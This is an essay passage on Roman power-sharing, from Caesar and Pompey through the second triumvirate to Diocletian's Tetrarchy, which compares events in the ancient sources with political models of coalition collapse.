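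In 51 the consul Marcus Marcellus proposed removing Caesar from his command early, arguing that the victory at Alesia had ended the war in Gaul. Pompey objected that this would be an insult, but made it clear that Caesar must give up the command when his term expired. Historians still disagree about the date it was due to expire.

Each side had a reasonable case. A law passed by the Roman people allowed Caesar to stand for consul in his absence, and Morstein-Marx argues that many citizens thought such a law outranked the wishes of senators. His opponents could reply that an election held with a candidate's legions close by would not be free. In August 50 BC the politician Marcus Caelius, who kept Cicero informed of the news, wrote to him that Pompey would not allow Caesar to become consul unless he first gave up his army and provinces, while Caesar was convinced that he could not be safe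 without his army.

Curio, now secretly in Caesar's pay, proposed that Caesar and Pompey should both disarm or neither should. In Plutarch's *Lives*, he argues that two equal forces would keep the peace, and that weakening one would double the strength of the other. Pompey offered to resign his command before it expired. Curio replied that a promise was not enough and that Pompey should resign at once, while he still had Caesar to fear. Although Curio was a paid advocate, his argument is a fair statement of the commitment problem, since nobody could have held Pompey to his word once Caesar had dismissed his men.

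The Senate then asked Caesar and Pompey for one legion each to defend Syria against the Parthians. Pompey offered the legion he had lent to Caesar, so both came out of Caesar's army. The two legions spent the winter at Capua, in southern Italy, and never went to Syria.

### Three hundred and seventy to twenty-two

In December 50 the consul Gaius Marcellus, a cousin of Marcus, had the Senate vote separately on whether to send successors to Caesar and whether to take Pompey's command away. A majority agreed to the first and refused the second. Curio then asked whether both men should disarm. Appian reports that 370 senators voted for this and 22 against, and Plutarch also puts the minority at 22. Marcellus dismissed the senators with the words "Enjoy your victory and have Caesar for a master." The vote suggests that most of them cared more about avoiding a war than about which man won.

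Soon afterwards a false rumour spread that Caesar was marching on Rome. Curio blocked a motion to send the Capua legions against him, so Marcellus, acting on his own authority, went to Pompey outside the city, handed him a sword and told him to defend the country. Pompey promised to obey, "unless we can do better". The 370 senators who had voted for both generals to give up their commands had no soldiers to enforce the decision, so it depended on both men complying. Neither had attended the vote, because Caesar was in the north and Pompey, as commander of an army, could not legally enter the city.

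Rome had resolved a similar standoff twenty years earlier. In 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus both kept armies near the city, each with an excuse for not disbanding first. A crowd in the Forum begged them to make peace. Crassus got up and offered Pompey his hand, and Appian says the people refused to leave until both had given written orders to disband. Pompey and Crassus had three advantages that Caesar and Pompey lacked in 50: they were face to face, they gave their orders together, and neither was about to lose an office that kept him safe from the other.

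According to Appian, Caesar then offered through his friends to give up everything except two legions, Illyricum and northern Italy, which he would keep until his election. Pompey was satisfied, but the consuls refused. Curio then carried a letter from Caesar to Rome in three days and delivered it on 1 January 49. In it, Caesar offered to disarm if Pompey did so at the same time, and threatened otherwise to come quickly to avenge his country and himself. The senators took the letter as a declaration of war.

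When the senators next voted on who should disarm, Cassius Dio's *Roman History* records that only Curio and Caelius refused to vote that Caesar should. Nobody voted that Pompey should, and his troops were just outside the city. Dio says the senators voted by walking to one side of the chamber so that shame or fear would not sway them, but this seems unlikely to have worked. Antony and another tribune on Caesar's side fled north disguised as slaves, and Caesar showed them to his troops. In Caesar's *Civil War*, the men of the thirteenth legion, the only one with him, shout that they are ready to defend their general and the tribunes.

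Caesar's opponents had misjudged his strength. Marcellus had told the Senate that he could see ten legions coming over the Alps, but Caesar had brought only about 5,000 infantry and 300 cavalry. Pompey believed officers who assured him that Caesar's men were worn out and would desert, so he made few preparations. He had to abandon Italy and lost the decisive battle in Greece in 48. He then sought refuge in Egypt, where courtiers killed him that year. Caesar became dictator, eventually without a time limit. No surviving partner could check him, so this was a full collapse in the strict sense. He pardoned many of his defeated opponents, some of whom helped to stab him to death in March 44.

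### What Crassus's death explains

Crassus's death at Carrhae left Caesar and Pompey as a pair, which is nearly always unstable in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But the two men did not go to war for another three and a half years, which is a reason to doubt that Crassus's death led directly to the war.

Caesar delayed because he was busy with revolts in Gaul until 51. Pompey's delay is harder to explain, because he could have moved against Caesar in 53 or early 52, when much of Gaul was in arms. Instead he left Caesar alone, and later in 52 he backed the law that let Caesar stand for election in his absence. He would hardly have backed it if he had expected a fight to the finish.

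It is also unclear whether Crassus had been keeping the peace, as the third man does in the model. He had spent much of the 50s enjoying Pompey's troubles. He might well have helped Caesar against Pompey, but we can't know whether he would have helped Pompey against Caesar. His death left Pompey free to look for partners elsewhere, and he found them among Cato's friends, some of whom were keener on a confrontation than he was. If Appian is right about the last offer, Caesar and Pompey had a deal and outsiders blocked it. But Appian also thought that Pompey habitually hid his intentions, so Pompey's satisfaction with the offer may have been feigned.

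The end of Caesar's command explains the timing much better than Crassus's death does. Under the laws of 55, Caesar and Pompey would have become private citizens at about the same time. Pompey's new term in 52 meant that Caesar would lose his army first, on a date everyone could foresee. Fearon and Powell's models explain war by this kind of expected shift in power. Crassus's death probably made the partnership more fragile, but two partners whose commands expired together might have stayed allied much longer.

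### Whether the war had to happen

In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), the American historian Erich Gruen argued that the Republic was not close to collapse in 50 BC and that "Civil war caused the fall of the Republic, not vice versa". The book shocked many of his colleagues. Michael Crawford objected in his review, "Hamlet without the Prince", that a historian's job is to use hindsight, because only the outcome shows which earlier events mattered.

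Morstein-Marx sides with Gruen, though he grants that Crawford has a point. He recalls the English political theorist James Harrington, who explained in 1656 why the fall of the monarchy was as natural as a man's death, and predicted that a restored king would last only a few years. Charles II was restored four years later. The historian Ernst Badian had made a similar point about Rome, suggesting that if a few mistakes and some luck had gone the other way, scholars might now be explaining why no one could ever have set up a monarchy there.

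The 370 votes and the number of offers that came close to succeeding are fairly strong evidence that Caesar and Pompey did not have to fight in 49. Martin Jehne, a German historian of Caesar, still defends a version of the separate claim that the Republic would soon have broken down anyway. Violent elections, long commands and large armies certainly made a breakdown possible. Morstein-Marx replies that nobody can know it would have come without this war, which set off nearly two decades of further fighting and did enough damage by itself to destroy the old constitution.

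Some ancient writers blamed the alliance itself for the civil war. Asinius Pollio, who served under Caesar, began his history of the civil wars with the year 60. Cato, in an often repeated remark, said that the friendship between Pompey and Caesar had done the harm, not their quarrel. This view has some merit, since the pact gave Caesar his command in Gaul and its renewal gave Pompey and Crassus armies. But it didn't oblige them to fight each other, and for most of the decade they didn't. Morstein-Marx thinks that anyone tracing the war back that far should look at Cato himself, who chose to oppose Pompey at the height of his power and Caesar at the same time.

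## Octavian, Antony and Lepidus, 43 to 27 BC

Caesar's murder in March 44 BC split his followers. Some backed Mark Antony, who was consul that year, and others backed Octavian, Caesar's eighteen-year-old great-nephew and adopted heir. In the spring of 43, Octavian fought for the Senate against Antony near Mutina, now Modena. Marcus Lepidus, who governed provinces in Gaul and Spain, joined Antony that May after their soldiers began to fraternise. Lepidus wrote to the Senate that his men had left him no choice.

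By the autumn Caesar's assassins, Brutus and Cassius, were raising armies in the east, and all three men had more to fear from them than from one another. Appian writes that the three met on a small island in a river near Mutina. Octavian and Antony each brought five legions and stationed them opposite each other. Lepidus went over first, searched the island and shook his cloak to signal that it was safe. They talked from morning till night for two days and agreed to create a new office for themselves.

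### An office for three

The tribune Publius Titius put the *lex Titia* to an assembly in Rome while the triumvirs' soldiers surrounded the voters. The assembly passed it on 27 November 43 BC, with no time to consider it. The law gave Octavian, Antony and Lepidus five years to restore the state. They could make or annul laws without asking the Senate or the people, judge cases without appeal and choose the magistrates. The classicist Christopher Pelling, in *The Cambridge Ancient History* (ed. Bowman, Champlin and Lintott, 1996), dates the start of absolute rule at Rome to this law.

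All three had the same legal powers, and nobody above them could settle a quarrel. They hoped to avoid quarrels by dividing the provinces, though Brutus and Cassius still held the east. Antony took northern Italy and most of Gaul, Lepidus took southern Gaul and Spain, and Octavian took Sicily, Sardinia and, by Appian's account, Africa.

The division of the army was less equal. Lepidus had ten legions and agreed to keep three to guard Rome, giving three to Octavian and four to Antony so that each could lead twenty against Brutus and Cassius. The rulers in Fan's model weaken themselves by destroying some of their own power, but Lepidus also strengthened the other two by giving them some of his. Pelling thinks that Lepidus owed his place less to his army than to his family and connections. Two other generals, Plancus and Pollio, had done as much as he did that year but got no share in the office.

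### The proscriptions

The triumvirs also drew up a proscription, a list of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. The dictator Sulla had done the same some forty years earlier. According to Appian, a free man received 25,000 drachmas for each head, and a slave received 10,000 drachmas and his freedom. Anyone who hid a victim went on the list too.

Appian puts the total at about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the wealthy order below the senators. His figure for senators roughly matches the combined total of the successive lists of 17, 130 and 150 names he mentions later. *Proscriptions* compares Appian with Cassius Dio, who thought nobody could work out how many people died or fled, partly because the list kept changing.

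The triumvirs had some men killed for their villas because they needed money. Brutus and Cassius were collecting the revenues of Asia, and years of war had exhausted Italy. According to Appian, the triumvirs also wanted to destroy their personal enemies before going abroad, so that nobody could upset their arrangements while they were away. Outsiders had helped to wreck a settlement between Caesar and Pompey in 50 BC, and the triumvirs killed or drove out the people most likely to do the same to them. Cicero, who had spent months attacking Antony in speeches, was among the first to die.

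Sharing power made the proscription list longer because each man had his own enemies. The three admitted this in their edict, arguing that "three persons will have more enemies than one". They also gave up relatives and friends to one another in exchange for the names they wanted.

### Promises made and kept

Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius at Philippi, in northern Greece, in October 42. Antony took most of the credit, since Octavian was ill and missed the first of the two battles. They then redivided the provinces. Antony took southern Gaul from Lepidus and Octavian took Spain from him, which left Lepidus with Africa at most. Cassius Dio writes that Lepidus lost provinces because he had not shared in the victory.

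Octavian helped Antony reduce Lepidus's power, although the weaker plotter should refuse to do this in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Octavian may have thought it safe because Lepidus was losing provinces but still held his office. He may also have doubted that Antony would keep his advantage, which Antony eventually lost.

Octavian had to find land in Italy for the discharged soldiers, which meant evicting the people who farmed it. Antony's brother Lucius, consul in 41, took their side and fought Octavian, who starved him out of Perusia, now Perugia, early in 40. Thirteen of Antony's legions did not intervene because their commanders did not know what Antony wanted. That summer Antony's governor in Gaul died, and Octavian took over the province and its army. Antony sailed for Italy with his fleet and besieged Brundisium, now Brindisi.

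The soldiers stopped the war. Some of Octavian's men turned back on the march south, and delegations from both armies pressed for a compromise. The resulting treaty of Brundisium was the first of three attempts in four years to repair the triumvirs' agreement. The second brought in Sextus Pompeius, a son of Pompey, whose fleet controlled Sicily and was blocking grain shipments to Rome.

| Agreement | What the parties promised | What they delivered |
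|---|---|---|
| Brundisium, September 40 | Antony takes the east, Octavian the west and Lepidus Africa. Both Antony and Octavian may recruit in Italy. Antony marries Octavian's sister, Octavia. | The marriage went ahead and the frontier held until the final war, but Antony had trouble recruiting in Italy. |
| Misenum, summer 39 | Sextus keeps Sicily, Sardinia and Corsica and gains the Peloponnese for five years. He lifts his blockade and builds no more ships. | Antony stalled over the Peloponnese, and raids on the grain ships continued. Octavian and Sextus were at war by spring 38. |
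| Tarentum, summer 37 | Antony gives Octavian 120 warships for use against Sextus. Octavian gives Antony 20,000 soldiers for a war with Parthia. They renew the triumvirate for five years. | Antony handed over the ships at once. Octavia brought him 2,000 soldiers two years later. |

Lepidus attended none of these negotiations. The pact with Sextus failed quickest, and it probably weakened Sextus because it let his exiled supporters go home. One of his admirals then defected to Octavian, handing over Sardinia and Corsica along with sixty ships and three legions.

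At Tarentum, Antony and Octavian made a show of trust. According to Appian, they reached opposite banks of a river at the same moment. Antony jumped into a small boat and rowed out alone, and Octavian did the same. They argued in midstream over whose bank to land on. Octavian won and spent the night in Antony's quarters without guards.

The exchange they agreed on was flawed because Antony had to deliver his ships immediately, while Octavian could send his infantry later. Antony had reasons to accept. His fleet was expensive to keep, he needed Italian infantry, and Octavian controlled Italy. But once he had handed over the ships, he could not make Octavian send the men. Cassius Dio writes that Antony did receive heavy infantry in return for ships, but Pelling, like most historians, accepts that the 20,000 soldiers never arrived. Octavian eventually sent back about half the ships, after using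 them to win his war.

Antony's side had broken promises too. After Philippi, Antony borrowed two legions from Octavian and promised that his own commander in Italy would replace them, but the commander never did. By 37 neither partner could trust the other's word, so it is a little surprising that Antony still accepted a promise from Octavian in return.

The triumvirs' legal term expired at the end of 38 BC. For several months it was unclear whether their orders were lawful, but people still obeyed them.

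### How Lepidus lost twenty-two legions

In July 36 Octavian attacked Sicily from several sides. Lepidus had not helped when Octavian asked him two years earlier, but this time he came from Africa with twelve legions. Four more followed, but Sextus's fleet destroyed two of them at sea. Lepidus spent much of the campaign in the west of the island while Octavian struggled in the east. On 3 September Octavian's friend Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet off Naulochus. According to Suetonius's life of Augustus, Antony later jeered that Octavian had lain on his back staring at the sky until Agrippa won.

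Sextus fled, leaving eight legions in Messana, now Messina. Agrippa wanted to wait for Octavian before accepting their surrender. Lepidus accepted it himself and, to win them over, let them join his own troops in plundering the town. He now had twenty-two legions and claimed Sicily, arguing that he had landed there first. He offered, alternatively, to exchange Sicily and Africa for the provinces he had lost after Philippi. The demand had some justification, since according to Cassius Dio he was claiming the rights of a colleague after Octavian had treated him as a lieutenant.

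Appian says the soldiers were furious at the prospect of another civil war. They admired Octavian's energy and thought Lepidus lazy. Lepidus's own men also resented sharing the plunder with a defeated enemy. Octavian sent agents to talk to them, especially to Sextus's former soldiers, who worried that their surrender terms would be worthless unless he confirmed them. Then he rode to the camp, left most of his cavalry at the entrance and walked in with a few companions.

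Sextus's former soldiers were the first to desert to Octavian. Lepidus rushed out and fighting started. A weapon struck Octavian's breastplate, and he had to flee. But more units left during the night, and the men whom Lepidus armed to stop them picked up their standards and left as well. Lepidus clung to one of the standards until its bearer told him, "Let go, or you are a dead man." The cavalry left last and sent to ask Octavian whether they should kill Lepidus, and he told them not to.

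Force plays a larger part in Dio's account. The first visit fails, Octavian returns with his whole army and besieges the camp, and the soldiers slip away in small groups because they fear capture. Both writers agree that there was no pitched battle and that the army left gradually.

Octavian stripped Lepidus of his provinces and his place in the triumvirate without consulting Antony. He let Lepidus keep his property and his post as chief priest, which by law was for life. Lepidus lived under guard in Italy for more than twenty years and, according to Appian, asked favours of men he had once proscribed.

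Lepidus lost all twenty-two of his legions in a matter of days, though Octavian had only about twenty-one on Sicily. Eight of Lepidus's legions had only just joined him. Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that Lepidus should have been safe, because Antony had good reason to protect him from a removal that would leave Antony alone with Octavian. But the model assumes that each man's power is fixed, and Antony was besieging a city in what is now north-western Iran and could do nothing in time.

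Lepidus's fall also fits poorly with the model of the three-person duel, in which the weakest man does best by holding his fire. Lepidus mostly did hold back. He achieved nothing in the war over Perusia, ignored Octavian's appeal in 38 and may have hoped in Sicily that Octavian and Sextus would wear each other out. He fell only after he claimed the island, which one could count as finally taking a shot. But his earlier caution was part of what his soldiers held against him. A general who waits may lose the respect of his men, a risk that the duel leaves out.

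At Brundisium, Antony and Octavian had stayed partners because their soldiers disliked civil war and neither could count on his men to fight. In Sicily the same feeling ruined Lepidus, whose men saw going over to Octavian as the quickest way to peace. It then led part of Octavian's army, which now numbered forty-five legions, to mutiny and demand discharge and rewards. When he offered crowns and purple-bordered clothes, a tribune named Ofilius called them toys for boys and said that soldiers wanted land and money. Ofilius vanished the next day. Octavian discharged 20,000 men and promised cash to the rest.

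### Two halves of an empire

Antony's siege failed, and he lost about a third of his army in the campaign. From then on Octavian had the better record as well as the better position. Yet the two men did not fight for another five years, probably partly because the empire was divided between them and each had his own army, revenue and foreign enemies. In Dio's account, they turned on each other openly only after Sextus was dead, the king of Armenia was a prisoner and the Parthians were giving no trouble.

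The crises before 36 also arose over land and recruits in Italy, which Antony and Octavian still shared, and over the sea routes that fed Rome, which neither controlled. The line between east and west, which ran through Scodra in modern Albania, caused no comparable trouble.

But dividing the provinces also made a larger war possible. After 40 BC each man governed what was almost a separate state, and many of his supporters depended on him alone. The division also determined what Octavian and Antony could say about each other. Octavian could present himself as the defender of Italy, while Antony, whose power depended on eastern kings and cities, behaved increasingly like an eastern ruler. The division seems to have delayed the war but made a negotiated settlement less likely when it came.

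Pelling doubts that both Octavian and Antony wanted a breach. In 33 nearly all of Antony's legions were still in the far east of his territory, and he was thinking about another war with Parthia. Octavian had been training his troops in Illyricum, close to the line dividing their territories. Antony may have been content to share the Roman world, or he may just have been naive.

### From the Donations to Actium

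Late in 34 Antony held a ceremony in Alexandria with Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt and mother of three of his children. He proclaimed her and Caesarion, her son by Caesar, rulers of Egypt, Cyprus and part of Syria. His six-year-old son Alexander received Armenia, Media and Parthia, although Antony had conquered only Armenia. Alexander's twin sister got Libya and Cyrene, and their two-year-old brother got Phoenicia, Cilicia and the rest of Syria.

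The Donations of Alexandria, as historians call these grants, fitted Antony's policy of ruling the east through loyal monarchs, but they gave Octavian useful material for propaganda. By promoting Caesar's son Caesarion, Antony also threatened Octavian's position as Caesar's heir, to which Octavian owed his name and many of his soldiers.

The triumvirate probably expired on the last day of 33. Both consuls of 32 supported Antony. Octavian came to the Senate with an armed escort, and the consuls and many senators left to join Antony. Two of Antony's associates, Plancus and Titius, deserted to Octavian and told him about Antony's will, which the Vestal Virgins held. Plutarch reports that Octavian seized it, marked the most damaging passages and read them to the Senate. He put most emphasis on a clause asking for burial in Egypt with Cleopatra. Many senators thought it wrong to hold a living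 man to account for what he wanted done after his death. Since Octavian alone chose what to read, nobody can now tell how much of what he read was genuine.

Later in 32 the towns of Italy swore an oath of loyalty to Octavian personally. In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, the account of his career that he left for public display after his death, he claims that all Italy took the oath of its own accord and demanded him as leader. But Suetonius says Octavian excused the people of Bononia, now Bologna, because they were old dependants of Antony's family, so the other towns can hardly have been free to refuse. The oath was still useful to Octavian because his office had lapsed. He then had Rome declare war on Cleopatra alone, so that he could call it a foreign war.

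Antony brought his army and fleet to Actium, on the west coast of Greece, where Agrippa cut his supply lines. Hunger, disease and desertion weakened his forces through the summer. On 2 September 31 BC he tried to break out by sea. Cleopatra's ships escaped and he followed them, leaving most of his forces behind. Plutarch says that nineteen undefeated legions waited seven days for him to return and then went over to Octavian. The next summer Antony's remaining ships and cavalry deserted outside Alexandria, and he killed himself. Cleopatra killed herself soon afterwards. Octavian had spared Lepidus, who had no following left, but he executed Caesarion.

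### The republic handed back

In January 27 BC Octavian announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and asked him to keep governing Spain, Gaul and Syria for ten years. He kept Egypt too, and these provinces together held most of the legions. Elections continued, the Senate met and two consuls took office every year, but no one in Rome had the power to dismiss him. The collapse into one-person rule was complete, even though he had restored more of the old constitution than the triumvirs had respected.

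Augustus wrote the account of his rise to power as the winner, and it leaves out a good deal. He writes that the people elected him triumvir, but does not mention the soldiers around the assembly. He says that he punished Caesar's killers through the courts and spared all citizens who asked for mercy. He mentions neither the proscriptions nor Perusia, where his side executed all but one of the town councillors, and he does not name Antony or Lepidus. As Milestone Documents' *Deeds of the Divine Augustus* observes, he calls his opponents in the civil wars a faction, pirates or assassins, although some held commands from the Senate just as official as his.

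The other sources do not fully correct Augustus's own account. Appian's surviving history of the civil wars stops with the death of Sextus Pompey, so historians rely heavily on Dio and Plutarch for the last years. Cooley warns in her edition of the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* that Dio wanted to portray Augustus as a model ruler. Pelling adds that Octavian's propaganda spread many of the stories about Antony and Cleopatra, and that later writers embroidered them. The broad course of events is secure, but the evidence for Antony's supposed infatuation is much weaker.

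Augustus says he held absolute control "by universal consent" before he gave it up. He claims that afterwards he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more power than his colleagues in each office. This was legally correct for the consulship. His fellow consul in 27 was Agrippa, who had commanded his fleets at Naulochus and Actium.

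## The four emperors of Diocletian's system, AD 293 to 324

For most of the three centuries after Augustus, Rome had a single emperor, or an emperor and a relative who shared his title. In practice the armies often chose the emperor, and in the middle of the third century they chose a new one every few years. Soldiers acclaimed Diocletian, an officer from Dalmatia, in November 284. Zangenberg (2018) notes in *Scelerum inventor et malorum machinator* that more than twenty emperors and pretenders had come to power as usurpers before him. Diocletian's rival Carinus had the larger army, but it deserted Carinus in battle the next year.

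Unlike the triumvirs, who began as partners, Diocletian was sole ruler before he took on partners, first one and later two more. Historians call this rule by four the Tetrarchy. It lasted twelve years under Diocletian, who then retired, and nineteen years later one man again ruled alone.

### Why Diocletian wanted colleagues

In 285 Diocletian sent Maximian, a fellow officer, to put down a peasant revolt in Gaul, with the junior title of Caesar. Diocletian raised him to Augustus, the senior title, probably on 1 April 286, according to the Dickinson College Commentaries. Maximian soon lost Britain to Carausius, a naval commander with orders to clear the Channel of Frankish and Saxon pirates. Carausius caught many of them but never returned all their loot. Eutropius, writing in the later fourth century, says in the ninth book of his *Short History* that people suspected Carausius of letting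 the pirates through to rob them afterwards. Maximian sentenced him to death, and Carausius declared himself emperor.

An empire with several threatened frontiers needed several large armies, but the emperor could lead only one himself. Any successful general might declare himself emperor, as Carausius did, and a general sent to fight him could do the same. But a general who was already an emperor had much less to gain from a revolt.

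Of the four emergencies that Eutropius gives as the reason for appointing two more emperors in 293, only Carausius in Britain was a pressing danger that year. Key to Umbria's *Creation of the Tetrarchy (293 AD)*, a web page that relies heavily on the historian Timothy Barnes, puts the other three later: the war with Persia in 296, the usurpation in Egypt in about 297, and the campaign against tribes attacking Africa in 297 to 299. Diocletian was also fighting the Sarmatians on the Danube in 293.

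Byron Waldron argues in *Dynastic Politics in the Age of Diocletian AD 284–311* (2022) that rebellion and regional discontent mattered more than foreign enemies. Anne Hunnell Chen, in her 2025 review of the book, thinks he draws the contrast too sharply. Diocletian and Maximian had both fought the Persians. The Persians had captured the emperor Valerian in 260, and Romans still told stories of his humiliation half a century later. Rebellion and foreign threats were also connected. Eutropius credits Postumus, a usurper in Gaul, with saving the west while the legitimate emperor neglected it.

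### Two seniors and two juniors

The new Caesars were Constantius, who had served under Maximian, and Galerius, who had probably served under Diocletian. Constantius married Maximian's stepdaughter Theodora, and Galerius married Diocletian's daughter Valeria. Eutropius says both had to divorce their wives first, though Constantius had probably remarried some years earlier. Each Caesar took part of his Augustus's name. Many historians say that each Augustus also adopted his Caesar, but it is unclear whether the adoptions were formal.

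The four had separate courts and armies. Constantius took over Maximian's palace at Trier and began recovering Britain, while Maximian moved to Milan. Diocletian stayed on the Danube at first, and Galerius probably went to Antioch, in Syria. These were areas of responsibility within one empire, and they changed as wars required. They issued laws in all four names. Barnes worked out that they shared their victory titles too, so when Constantius's side recovered Britain in 296, all four became "greatest victor over the Britons". This made it harder for one of them to build a reputation at the others' expense, as Caesar had done in Gaul.

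Court orators promoted the same idea in panegyrics, speeches in praise of an emperor. One told Maximian in 291 that he and Diocletian were better than natural brothers because they had chosen each other. Sculptors made the four look so alike that viewers could hardly tell them apart. The speeches are good evidence of what the emperors wanted people to believe, but an orator at court would not have mentioned a quarrel.

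The Christian writer Lactantius hated most of these men and wrote *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died* to show how God had punished them. He complains that each of the four tried to keep a larger army than any sole emperor had needed, until more people were drawing pay from the state than paying taxes. That is surely an exaggeration, but four courts must have been expensive.

### How equal they were

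Diocletian and Maximian held the same rank. From 293 they celebrated the same anniversaries, and Maximian received credit for extra years in office because he had started later. But Diocletian had chosen all his colleagues, and the historian Aurelius Victor, quoted in Key to Umbria, wrote that they looked up to him as a father or a mighty god. Diocletian associated himself with Jupiter, king of the gods, and Maximian with Hercules, who in Zangenberg's account stood for heroic energy and obedience.

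The Caesars were plainly subordinate to the Augusti. They had armies, but the two praetorian prefects, who oversaw justice and taxes, each served an Augustus. Eutropius reports that after Galerius lost a battle to the Persians, Diocletian made Galerius run beside his chariot for several miles in scarlet robes. Ammianus Marcellinus, another fourth-century historian, writes that the Caesars obeyed like attendants. He takes this from letters a later emperor wrote to summon his own disobedient Caesar, so the emperor had a reason to exaggerate.

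Galerius then won a crushing victory over Persia and became harder to treat as a subordinate. Lactantius claims that when Galerius saw his title in letters, he shouted, "How long am I to be Caesar?" In 303 Galerius and Diocletian began a persecution of Christians without consulting Maximian or Constantius. Maximian complied. Constantius demolished churches but, according to Lactantius, left the worshippers alone. Lactantius may have been flattering Constantius, whose son Constantine ruled the west when Lactantius wrote, but the story still suggests that a Caesar with his own provinces could quietly ignore part of an order.

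Maximian was in a stronger position because he controlled Italy, Africa and an army, and Diocletian could hardly have removed him without a war. The two senior emperors therefore shared power in fact as well as in name, although Diocletian led. The Caesars probably had no such share, at least before Galerius's victory.

### The handover of 1 May 305

Diocletian fell seriously ill in 304 and did not appear in public again until March 305. On 1 May he abdicated outside Nicomedia (now İzmit, Turkey), and Maximian abdicated at Milan the same day. Eutropius says that Diocletian proposed the joint retirement because of his age and that Maximian agreed reluctantly. Constantius and Galerius became the new Augusti. They needed two new Caesars, and both Constantius and Maximian had grown sons.

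Constantine, Constantius's son, was probably in his early thirties and an officer at Diocletian's court. Maxentius, Maximian's son, was about ten years younger and lived near Rome. In Lactantius's account, everyone at Nicomedia was looking at Constantine when Diocletian named Severus and Maximin Daia instead. Galerius pushed Constantine aside and pulled his relative Daia forward. Diocletian took off his purple robe, put it on Daia and left for Dalmatia as a private citizen.

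Lactantius blames Galerius, and describes a private conversation in which Galerius threatens Diocletian, demands Caesars who will fear him, and reduces the old man to tears. Galerius says that two equals can easily live in harmony but four never can. He also complains of fifteen years on the Danube, although he had been Caesar for only twelve and had spent part of that time fighting in the east. Lactantius says he relied on well-informed people, but it is hard to see who could have told him about this conversation.

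Waldron doubts the story as well. According to Chen's summary, he argues that Lactantius, as a Christian, would have had little access to court politics, and that Diocletian's later return to public business contradicts the claim that his mind was failing. Waldron also notes that the emperors passed over their sons in 293, 305 and 308, which looks like a consistent policy of choosing experienced soldiers. Even Galerius did not propose his own son as his replacement. Yet the choice of Severus and Daia favoured Galerius so strongly that Waldron thinks Galerius and Diocletian planned it without consulting the western emperors. Diocletian may have sincerely wanted to choose on merit, while Galerius made sure that the qualified candidates were his own allies.

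### System or improvisation

Zangenberg has no doubt that Diocletian invented the Tetrarchy as a system, though he thinks it took years to perfect. It combined promotion by merit with the appearance of a family, and it settled the succession before anyone died. Zangenberg notes that even Lactantius, who had no wish to praise Diocletian, has Galerius call for preserving Diocletian's arrangement of two senior and two junior rulers. The speech is probably invented, but it shows that a contemporary thought of the arrangement as Diocletian's design.

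Waldron sees more improvisation, at least in 293. A later chronicle places Galerius's appointment as Caesar at Nicomedia on 1 March, but Diocletian issued laws at Sirmium, in modern Serbia, until late February and could not have reached Nicomedia in time. Waldron concludes that Galerius became Caesar somewhat later than Constantius, and that someone afterwards gave them the same anniversary. Key to Umbria suggests, more simply, that both ceremonies took place on 1 March and that Galerius's was at Sirmium.

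In *Galerius and the Will of Diocletian* (2009), Bill Leadbetter argues that the "tetrarchy" is an invention of modern historians. Lactantius never uses the word, and no known law specified how long an emperor should serve or who should choose the next Caesar.

The appointments up to 293 look like responses to events. The handover of 305 is much harder to explain that way, because two emperors in distant cities abdicated on the same day and their replacements were ready. Lactantius says Galerius also meant to retire after twenty years, as Diocletian had, which would suggest that retirement was becoming a custom. But only one succession went as planned, so the evidence supports at most a plan for that handover, which Diocletian's successors might have turned into a rule.

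### Two excluded sons

Constantius asked Galerius to send Constantine to him. According to Lactantius, Galerius gave permission one evening but meant to stop him on the road, and Constantine left that night, taking the horses from the main posting stations so that nobody could follow. Constantius died at York in July 306, and his soldiers acclaimed Constantine as emperor.

Constantine sent Galerius his portrait, wreathed in laurel, as a request for recognition. Galerius wanted to burn it, but his advisers warned him that the soldiers had never liked the unknown Caesars and would join Constantine if he marched. Galerius compromised by making Severus the new Augustus and accepting Constantine as the junior Caesar. This restored the arrangement of two seniors and two juniors, which might have lasted.

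In October the Praetorian Guard at Rome, whose numbers Galerius had been cutting, killed some officials and proclaimed Maxentius emperor. Galerius was also sending tax assessors to the city, so Maxentius had popular support. This time Galerius refused to compromise, partly because there were already two Caesars. He sent Severus to retake Rome with the army that Maxentius's father, Maximian, had commanded for years. Maxentius invited Maximian to become emperor again, and Maximian, who had never wanted to retire, accepted. Severus's men deserted him, and he surrendered and died.

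Galerius himself invaded Italy in 307, but his army was too small to surround Rome, and some of his legions changed sides. According to Lactantius, he threw himself at the feet of the rest and kept them only by promising enormous payments. Maximian had meanwhile gone to Gaul and married his daughter Fausta to Constantine to win him over. He soon tired of sharing power with his son Maxentius and tore the purple robe from his shoulders in front of the troops. Maximian expected his old soldiers to support him, but they sided with Maxentius and drove Maximian out.

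### The conference at Carnuntum

In November 308 Galerius called a conference at Carnuntum, a fortress on the Danube east of modern Vienna. He invited Diocletian, who had ignored Maximian's letters urging him to take power again. Maximian came too. They made Licinius, an old comrade of Galerius, Augustus in place of Severus. Caesars were supposed to move up when a senior place fell vacant, but Licinius, who had never been a Caesar, was promoted over Constantine and Daia.

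Lactantius counts six men ruling at once after the meeting: Galerius, Licinius, Daia, Constantine, Maxentius and Maximian. Daia protested that he had held imperial rank longer than Licinius and would no longer accept being called Caesar. Galerius first begged him to respect his elders, then gave Daia and Constantine the new title "sons of the Augusti". When Daia wrote that his army had saluted him as Augustus anyway, Galerius gave in and let Daia and Constantine share the senior title with himself and Licinius. This ended the difference in rank that had kept the juniors below the seniors since 293.

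| Date | Senior emperors | Junior emperors | Others claiming power |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 293 | Diocletian, Maximian | Constantius, Galerius | Carausius |
| May 305 | Constantius, Galerius | Severus, Daia | None |
| End of 306 | Galerius, Severus | Daia, Constantine | Maxentius, Maximian |
| November 308 | Galerius, Licinius | Daia, Constantine | Maxentius, Maximian |
| Summer 311 | Constantine, Licinius, Daia | None | Maxentius |
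| Summer 313 | Constantine, Licinius | None | None |
| End of 324 | Constantine | Three of his sons | None |

### Constantine's route to sole rule

Maximian was the first of the six to fall. He went back to Constantine's court, gave up his imperial title and waited until Constantine was away fighting the Franks. Then he seized the treasury, paid the troops and spread word that Constantine had met with disaster. Constantine returned too quickly for Maximian to prepare, and the soldiers went back to Constantine's side. Maximian died at Marseilles in 310. Lactantius adds a second plot, in which Maximian stabs a eunuch whom Constantine had put in his own bed as a decoy, but this reads more like a folk tale.

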